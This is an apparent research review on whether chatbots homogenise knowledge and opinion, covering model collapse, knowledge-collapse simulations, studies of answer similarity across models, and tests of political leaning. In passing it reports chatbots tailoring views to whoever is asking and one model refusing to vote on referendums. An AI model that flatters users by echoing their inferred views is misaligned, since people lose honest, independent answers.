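Model collapse can happen without anyone changing their mind. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 for what happens when each model learns from text that the previous one wrote. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) reprints one of their examples, in which a small model had to continue a passage about medieval church towers. The original model wrote about churches, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

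Rare content disappears first, and chance alone can remove it. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, and the model reproduces the view at that same rate. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none contains the view. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn it. The output of later models can settle into a narrow range that no longer resembles the original text.

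The standard reply is that developers can keep the human text. A company that already has years of web pages on its servers has little reason to delete them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when each generation's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it. If every generation adds as much text as the original human collection, the human share is still a tenth after nine generations, whereas with replacement it is zero after one.

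*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the result as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two sides are partly measuring different things. One measures whether errors grow without limit across generations, and the other whether a model ends up worse than one trained only on human data. A model could easily end up somewhat worse without continuing to decline. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that a steady share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this with a proof that collapse is avoidable even as the human share approaches zero, given enough samples and some standard statistical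 assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

Most of this work treats model-written text as a random sample of what the model can produce. On the web, people choose which answers to publish, and companies choose which to train on. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves this filtering to future research. Filtering could keep out nonsensical text and still narrow the range of views if people mostly publish answers they already agree with.

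### When people stop looking elsewhere

Peterson is more concerned about people's knowledge than about the models'. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth having.

In his model, 25 people add to a shared pool of public knowledge. Knowledge is represented as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, a person can buy a sample from the whole curve at full price (the equivalent of a day in an archive), buy an AI sample from only the middle at a discount, or do nothing. The public's picture of the world is estimated from the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings that picture closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to seek out rare knowledge when others neglect it. They gradually learn from past rewards which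 source pays better.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. When AI samples cost the same as full ones, the distance was 0.09. It rose to 0.22 with a 20% discount on AI samples and to 0.40 with a 50% discount.

Those figures depend on two harsh assumptions. First, the AI in the standard version omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, so that the AI omitted only about 5%, the effect was minimal. How much real chatbots omit has to be measured. Second, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats existing public knowledge as all there is to know. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stops changing. Learning faster which source gives the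 better return also reduces the loss, and can offset a larger discount.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre at MIT, gives the example of a programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum. If an AI fixes the bug, nobody writes the post. General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it. Below a certain level it can keep declining, because knowing less makes learning less worthwhile, so people learn even less. In this model, a moderately accurate AI can leave people better off than a very accurate one.

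The spiral occurs only if people cut their own efforts sharply when AI advice improves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how sharply people cut back, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. The Stone Center accepts that new knowledge from AI would make collapse less likely, but expects public knowledge to erode anyway unless AI's contribution is very strong.

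The tradeoff between copying and learning also appears in Rogers's paradox, an older puzzle from anthropology. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that letting people copy others with little effort may not make a population better off on average, because copying works only while enough people are still learning at first hand. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) combines this paradox with model collapse by letting the models copy one another's text while people copy the models. It also describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox persisted with the AI, but disappeared when people could go back and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

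### Speed, checking and search

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses plain averaging instead of the growing confidence in Qiu and colleagues' model. People repeatedly move to a weighted average of their contacts' opinions and the chatbot's answer, while the chatbot moves toward a weighted average of everyone's opinions. The weights always add up to 1, so confidence can't build on itself. People eventually agree with one another whether or not there is a chatbot, and the researchers examine how close the agreed value is to the average of what everyone knew at the start.

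Suppose two-thirds of the town live north of the river, and residents are ten times as likely to be connected to a given person on their own side as to one on the other. Even without a chatbot, the northerners' evidence gets 78% of the influence instead of 67%. A chatbot could correct this by giving southerners more weight in training. But if it updates quickly, it mostly learns and repeats opinions that the northerners have already shaped. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues proved that above a certain updating speed, practically no choice of training weights reliably beats having no chatbot across a wide range of towns, though some choices do below that speed. The range is demanding, since for this town it must include cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected within their own side.

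They also found that several specialised chatbots, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with one general chatbot makes learning worse on at least one topic.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, build fact-checking into the loop. Their model tracks the amount of error among people and in the AI, which retrains on what people believe. If regulators don't filter the AI's output, errors die out when this quantity is below 1:

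(1 − share of errors removed by checking) × (share of information from people × amplification + share from AI)

Amplification is how much a social network magnifies errors as people pass them on. When amplification is 1, the network passes errors on without magnifying them, the part in the second pair of brackets equals 1, and any checking makes the errors die out. If checking removes 10% of errors, 30% of information comes from AI and amplification is 1.2, the result is 1.03 and errors grow. If the AI's share rises to 50%, the result falls to 0.99 and errors fade, because people get less of their information through the network that magnifies errors. So by Bos and Bosi's own formula, heavier use of AI can make the loop safer. Retraining speed isn't part of the condition, so it affects how fast errors grow or fade but not which of the two happens.

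A loop can also run without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can pick up their own earlier words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated this kind of search, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and found that answers collapsed when the model had written the retrieved documents itself. Software that detects AI text wouldn't fully solve this, because a journalist might get a list of the best films of all time from ChatGPT and then write the article unaided.

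### What the models predict

Most of these theories predict a fall in variety, which Qiu and colleagues looked for in real chat logs after new GPT versions came out. Because the theories share this prediction, finding such a fall wouldn't show which of them is right. Their other predictions differ more.

| Theory | What researchers could look for |
|---|---|
| Lock-in (Qiu and colleagues) | Users and chatbot grow more confident together, and strong new evidence moves them less each year. Communities with different early opinions settle on different answers. |
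| Model collapse | Rare facts and phrasings disappear from newer models first, and sooner where developers discard older human text. |
| Knowledge collapse (Peterson) | People consult fewer unusual sources as AI gets cheaper, mainly in fields where its answers are narrow. |
| Declining effort (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar) | People post fewer solutions in public as AI advice improves, even if no company trains on users' data. |
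| Fast updating (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) | Chatbots that companies update more often drift further toward the groups that supply most of the data. |
| Contagion (Bos and Bosi) | Errors from AI persist where people share faster than they check, whatever the retraining schedule. |
| Search loop (*RAG Collapse*) | Answers narrow between model releases, and recover when the chatbot's web search is off. |

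Timing is probably the easiest of these to check. A loop that runs through retraining should change a chatbot when a new version comes out, while one that runs through search or people's habits should cause gradual changes between versions. But new versions also change for reasons unrelated to users, so attributing a sudden shift on release day to the loop would still require a comparison with a model trained without user data.

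## Output tests: whether different chatbots give the same answers

Researchers test chatbots for homogeneity by putting the same questions to many models and measuring how similar the answers are. The results support the claim that rival chatbots answer alike, especially on creative tasks, although the best-known study overstated part of its case. It is less clear whether the answers are becoming more alike, because two large studies of successive models seem to have conflicting results.

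### How to measure similarity

Counting shared words would miss that "time is a thief" and "the years rob us" make the same point, so most researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the program until texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list gives the coordinates of an arrow, and a smaller angle between two arrows means the texts are more similar. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

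Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for water and one for theft. "Time is a river" might get (4, 1), "time is a flood that robs us" (3, 2) and "time is a thief" (1, 4). To compare the river with the flood, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

(4 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (√17 × √13) = 0.94

The same sum for the river and the thief gives 0.47. Some studies report distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a low distance means the texts are alike.

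Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a neat meaning, and the similarity scores depend on which embedding model is used. *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring* used four embedding models to measure how similar a set of human-written summaries were, and the scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the model. A similarity of 0.8 therefore can't be called high or low without knowing which model produced it.

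Answers to the same question also resemble each other because they share a topic, a language and often a format, regardless of a chatbot's habits. To allow for this, researchers need a comparison group, ideally people answering the same question. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, pairs of questions that GPT-4o wrote about the same medical abstract had an average similarity of 0.91, while questions that people had written about the abstracts scored only 0.76 against GPT-4o's. The shared subject matter therefore doesn't explain all of the similarity between GPT-4o's questions. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, compares testing language models only against each other to calibrating a colour meter using only shades of grey.

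### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the most prominent test of this kind, reported in *Artificial Hivemind*. They started with 37,426 short English questions and requests that users had sent to GPT-4, and picked out the roughly 70% that had many possible good answers. More than half of these asked for creative writing, and others asked for explanations, analysis or ideas.

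The researchers put 100 of the open-ended queries to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of those models. Each model answered each query 50 times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, to 1.0, a setting that allows a lot of random variation.

For each model and query, the researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a baseline, pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

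Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, but since they belong to the same family, that match is little evidence of overlap between rival companies' models.

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional chart and described two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

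They also looked for a possible cause in how companies score answers. For 50 of the queries, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models matched the average human rating less well on answers that people liked about equally, and on answers that divided them. Some of that drop is expected, because any two sets of scores correlate less when the answers barely differ in quality. But if a reward model gives one of two equally popular answers a higher score, preference training will make that answer more common even though people don't prefer it.

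### What a re-analysis changed

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original baseline, the similarity between answers to different queries, was far too low. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air have almost nothing in common, so any two sensible answers to the same query will look similar by comparison.

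They measured the similarity between pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs in two ways, by grouping the answers' embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 read the answers. The typical similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea.

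Jiang and colleagues' figures are still higher than expected from this stricter comparison. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of their same-query pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Answering the same query therefore explains only part of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and obtained 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models. They used Claude to record what each answer compared time to. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

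| Time is compared to | New answers | Original study's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The river metaphor dominates, followed by many rarer ones, including a sculptor, a glacier and a calligrapher, so the description of two clusters was wrong. Many of the rarer metaphors in the new answers came from five models that tended to offer several to choose from. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85%.

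This correction is hardly reassuring, because if 90% of answers use the river, two picked at random will both use it about 81% of the time. The better objection is that time is an unusual topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 others, including love, travel and the internet. When they compared each model's answers with one another, time was the least varied of the 12. Across the topics, the most common idea accounted for 39% of answers on average, or 48% of those that Claude could classify. That is still a lot of repetition, but much less than the famous example suggests.

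Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight different models, and took this as a sign that the models had become hard to tell apart. The number would be one if each model's answers were similar only to each other, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody knows how many people the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 different people answered instead.

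The biggest gap in both papers is the lack of human answers to compare with the chatbots' answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps making the comparison may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three queries online, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of them, so they left the answers out.

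Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They softened the wording about the time metaphors, the repetition scores and the sampling test, but kept the main figures. They acknowledge that the river-and-weaver description may oversimplify, that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation, and that the cause of the similarity is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that the models are diverse. In the newer models they tested, the average similarity among each model's own answers was 0.805, in line with the original result. The answers became more varied when the researchers reworded the request.

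### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people, and found large differences. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies. The first, the alternate uses test, asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The second gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

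The researchers measured the distance between one participant's answers and another's, treating each model as a participant.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were far more alike than people's on every test, though individually they looked about as original. On the alternate uses test, the average originality score was 0.711 for models and 0.696 for people. Someone who tries one chatbot has no reason to suspect a problem, because the similarity appears only when several people compare their lists.

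Wenger and Kenett tested whether the models' answers were alike only because they shared a style. The models' first answers were wordier than people's, which can make texts look more alike, so the researchers changed the instructions until the lengths roughly matched. The distance between models rose only from 0.427 to 0.459. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, which have no sentence style to share, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap half as large as before but still large.

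Whether the models came from one company or several also made little difference. Across a longer list of objects, the average distance was 0.441 for five versions of Meta's Llama and 0.445 for the seven companies' models, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is rough because it covers so few models, but it suggests that someone who switches to a rival chatbot for fresh ideas may gain little.

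The study's participants worked online and could have used chatbots despite the researchers' checks. That would have made their answers more alike and hidden part of the gap. Answers that earlier researchers collected in person, before chatbots were common, showed roughly the same variety. Wenger and Kenett later published the work in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

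A single model can be even more repetitive. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) used the unrelated-words test and found "ocean" in more than 90% of the lists from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Scoring the lists separately doesn't reveal this repetition, because "ocean" is a good choice for any one list.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found the same pattern in stories, and did not rely on embeddings alone. The researchers took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories from a shared premise. For each prompt, they used two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models wrote two stories each from the same prompts.

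Judges in India and Nigeria then read stories in sets of three and decided which of two had a plot closer to the third. They agreed with each other 86% of the time. When one model wrote the third story, and a person and a second model wrote the other two, the judges chose the second model's story in 91% of judgments. When a person wrote the third story, and another person and a model wrote the other two, they still chose the model's story in eight of 11 cases.

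Eleven cases are very few, so the researchers automated the judging. GPT-5 split each story into themes, events and outcomes, and an embedding model compared them. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time and could handle 53,240 sets of three stories. When a story was by a person, another person's story was closer to it than a model's only 31% of the time. For most of the larger models, a model's second story was closer to its first than a story from another source was 80% to 90% of the time.

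Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something like an average story, which is fairly close to each human story but lacks the range of the whole group. This would explain why a person's story resembles a model's more than another person's. If the human stories were towns scattered around the edge of a map and the models' stories were a cluster of towns in the middle, most towns on the edge would be closer to the middle than to a random town elsewhere on the edge. Small models fit this pattern less well. In a separate comparison of three versions of a small model called OLMo, the human stories were no closer to the model's than to each other.

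These human comparisons have limits too. Popular Reddit stories aren't a random sample of human writing, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Creativity tests ask people to be different from one another, which few chatbot users want when they ask about a rash or a tax form. Models also aren't always more uniform than people. In the study of clinical summaries, a basic Llama setup produced more varied summaries than people did, while two more capable setups produced less varied ones. But for ideas and stories, a range of methods show that models are more uniform than people, which makes the leftover similarity in the Artificial Hivemind study easier to believe.

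### Why rivals might sound alike

Output tests provide little evidence about why chatbots give similar answers. Wenger told Duke University, her employer, that she expected limited variety because companies all train on the same internet and have the same goal for their models. According to AlgorithmWatch, later research from her lab found that models are more alike when their training data overlap more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources, or that models may have learned from text written by other models.

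Preference training could also contribute, but comparing finished chatbots can't separate its effect from that of pretraining. Thennal D K and Hatzel could examine this further because OLMo's developers publish versions from different stages of training. The version from before preference training repeated itself less than any other model they tested. This result comes from one small model family writing one kind of text, so it is only a clue to the cause.

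### Three years of creative answers

Most theories of a feedback loop predict that variety will fall over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, looked for this trend in 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026 (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026).

Each model answered each of the 100 queries from the Artificial Hivemind study once and took the alternate uses test with ten objects. The researchers sorted the models by release date into nine periods and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models within each period. Some companies release many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model per company at random in each period.

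The distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions, on both sets of questions. On the alternate uses questions, it fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real queries, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and mostly among models released since 2025.

The 1,000 repetitions show that the result doesn't depend on which model represents each company, but each model gave only one answer per question, so we don't know how much the result depends on the particular answers. Patel and colleagues also didn't control for length. In Wenger and Kenett's work, wordier instructions lowered the distance between the same models by about 0.03. If newer models write longer answers, that could explain some, but probably not all, of the fall on alternate uses. The fall on the real queries was only about 0.02, so length or some other change of style could explain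 all of it.

The alternate uses test has another weakness as a measure of change. Psychologists have used it for decades, and people's answers are available online. Newer models may have learned the same published answers, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected with the naming game. The real queries are closer to what users type, so the small decline seen with them is probably a better guide to how much ordinary answers have changed.

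Even if the trend is real, it isn't evidence of a feedback loop through users. Patel and colleagues note that they couldn't account for shared training data or for distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output. Either could make models more alike without anyone rating their answers.

### A wider range of claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging trend. Their paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, examines what chatbots say about the world and how varied their claims are. They tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics such as nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop. For each topic they used 200 prompts based on how real users ask for information, such as a request for an essay.

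The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits every answer into separate factual claims. The 1.7 million answers yielded about 70 million claims.
2. Another program groups claims that mean the same thing, by checking whether each one implies the other.
3. The researchers calculate a diversity score for each model and topic, based on how many groups there are and how evenly the claims are spread across them.
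4. Because a larger sample turns up more rare claims, they trim the samples until each covers about the same estimated share of everything that its source would say.

The score, known as Hill-Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count species. It gives the number of equally common claims that would produce the same variety. A chatbot that makes four claims about closing the main street, each equally often, scores 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6.

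In every model family except Qwen, newer models generally scored higher for variety than older ones. The largest jumps came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, even though the researchers searched only for the topic's name. The search results were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's claims, or equivalently, GPT-5's claims were about 16% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages covered less of what was available than the models' samples did. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news article about the study, wrongly gives 18.7% as GPT-5's shortfall.

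A user who opens one search result won't see that variety. Wright and colleagues compared 40 web pages with answers to 200 differently worded prompts, so their result is about what many people see collectively. That is the right comparison for a question about whole populations, but it is weaker evidence on whether one person learns more from a chatbot or from an evening of searching.

Giving the models search results raised their scores by about 70% on average. The benefit differed by country and was greater where the search results were more varied. Topics from the United States gained more than those from many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US. For five of the eight countries with a suitable Wikipedia in the local language, the models' English answers reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local one. The advantage of search may not last if model-written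 pages crowd out human ones, a risk examined in the simulations of search loops.

Larger models scored lower for diversity than smaller ones of the same generation. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so return to the same well-known facts. Or small models may score higher because they make more mistakes, since the score counts false claims the same way as true ones. The researchers say that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy. Counting false claims also leaves some doubt about what the rising scores of newer models mean, though mistakes could explain the trend only if newer models made more varied errors than older ones.

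*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) examines leading models in two fields, using questions with many valid answers, explanations or lines of reasoning. It finds that the models often repeated a small standard set of these. This is compatible with the trend Wright and colleagues found, since a model can give more varied responses than its predecessors and still leave out most of the valid ones.

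### How both trends can be true

Patel and colleagues compared different companies' models with one another, while Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims within each model. Differences between models and variety within each model can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in 2023 one chatbot always answered the main street question with points about trade and noise, and its rival with points about air quality and parking. If both cover all four topics by 2026, each chatbot's range has doubled, but their answers, which used to have nothing in common, now match.

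In that case, a resident who asks only one chatbot is better informed than before, but asking a second chatbot for another view adds less than it used to. The town as a whole hears the same four points as in 2023, though more people hear all of them. Neither study measured this combined range across all chatbots, which matters most for the variety of ideas that a population encounters.

The studies also tested different things at different times. The alternate uses task and most of the real queries require invention, while an essay on the Falklands War requires facts. Giving a model more knowledge or letting it search the web doesn't necessarily make its metaphors less predictable. The newest models Wright and colleagues tested date from 2025, about when the decline on real queries became most visible in Patel and colleagues' data.

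Longer answers could have contributed to both results. A longer answer tends to contain more claims, which can raise Wright and colleagues' score. It is also more likely to overlap with a competing chatbot's answer, which would lower the distances Patel and colleagues measured. Researchers could check this by applying both measures to the same set of answers, with a fixed length limit.

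## Output tests: which opinions chatbots favour, and where the leanings come from

Researchers measure chatbots' leanings with separate tests, because tests of similarity can't detect them. Most models score left of centre on political questionnaires. When researchers ask for essays, advice or votes on real laws instead, the lean often shrinks, changes direction or turns into agreement with whoever is asking.

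### Four ways to measure a leaning

Researchers can give a model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with the public's. If 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans agree with a statement, a model that agrees 50% of the time is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) presented a tool for making this comparison. According to Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the study behind the tool, by Santurkar and colleagues, found that leading models matched educated, liberal Americans better than they matched the public as a whole.

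Researchers can also let the model write freely and have people or another model judge which side the text favours. In a paired-prompt test, they ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for closing the main street to cars and an essay against it, and check whether the model puts more effort into one. Or they can show a model's answers to Democrats and Republicans and ask them which way the answers slant.

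These methods can give different results for the same model. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 50 public-policy questions to the model Muse Glimmer 30B. When it had to pick a side, it took a strong position on 73% of them. When a user asked for help thinking through the same questions, it reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies, and it never stated its own view in 282 policy replies. A questionnaire would make the model look opinionated, though most of its users would find it neutral. Free-text replies are the better guide to what a large population reads, but people who demand a one-word answer will get the forced-choice answer.

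### Left on questionnaires, less so on real votes

Törnberg and Schimmel gave six leading models three standard political tests, and all six leaned left on every one. On 1,540 Pew survey questions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 57% to 63% of the time. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, they were closer to Democrats 75% to 82% of the time.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar lean in Switzerland, but it mostly disappeared in a second test. In the first test, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models fell within a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average. Leading models also agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did (92.3%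 against 88.6%), so the test gives evidence of convergence as well as a left lean.

For the second test, Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini refused almost every time. Most of the other eight models now agreed most with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

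These referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of the 48, which looks a lot like memorisation. A model that has memorised results will tend to agree with whichever parties win most often, and that could be mistaken for centrism. But memorisation can't explain every model's answers, since Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matched the outcome only 60% of the time.

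A model that is centrist on average can still have strong leanings. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of American voters. It concludes that the models' overall preference is small because their extreme views on particular topics cancel out. Someone who asks about only one of those topics gets the extreme view.

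It's also hard to say where the centre is. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass, a popular online test, and reports that models gave much the same answers when told to be centrist as they did with no instruction. The test placed those answers on the libertarian left. Either the models' version of centrism is off-centre or the test's zero point is, since that point needn't match the average voter's position.

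### What users and companies see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge chatbots' answers, so they didn't have to define a political centre themselves. They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without saying which model wrote them, and collected 180,126 judgments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

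*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's. Because Democrats saw the left-wing slant too, it is harder to dismiss as Republican oversensitivity. Still, the method measures perceptions, and Hall concedes that an accurate answer may not look neutral to everyone.

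OpenAI's own test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), produced a much milder result. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for bias from 0 to 1, adding points for voicing personal opinions, covering one side more fully, inflaming the user's own slant, dismissing the user's view, or refusing without a good reason. The worst model, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged prompts, and angry liberal prompts had a larger effect than angry conservative ones.

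OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. Because that total includes answers about things like recipes and spreadsheets, the share of political answers that showed bias would have been more informative. At the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in July 2025, OpenAI's estimate would still allow up to 260,000 biased answers a day.

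Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model engaged equally well with both. Here are the results:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which it acknowledges can affect the scores. The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

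A good score on paired prompts is also weak evidence of how a model gives advice. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side of a question at nearly full strength when asked, but they differed greatly in how they behaved when a user wanted help with a decision.

### Tests from the 2026 elections

Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The two models agreed in less than a tenth of the races. Local politics made only a modest difference, and GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

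OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That's a fair point about how often voters would get such an answer, but the result is still hard to reconcile with any claim that all chatbots now share one political leaning.

A Swedish study gave six models ordinary writing tasks instead and found smaller differences. The models wrote about 107 political issues in 77 formats, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, producing about 148,000 texts. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and didn't favour any one party. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

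*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports how often a model took the same position in at least half of its texts on a neutrally worded issue. GPT was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok mostly supported the proposal on 50, and DeepSeek on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal, which could reflect how the researchers chose and worded the issues. It could also mean that models tend to support the proposals they are asked to write about, whatever the proposals' politics.

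### A leaning toward whatever already exists

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted. Harrison cautions that neutrality may itself become a slant by favouring the status quo. Chatbots already seem to lean this way.

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested models for this bias by changing which option was already in place. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping the pause.

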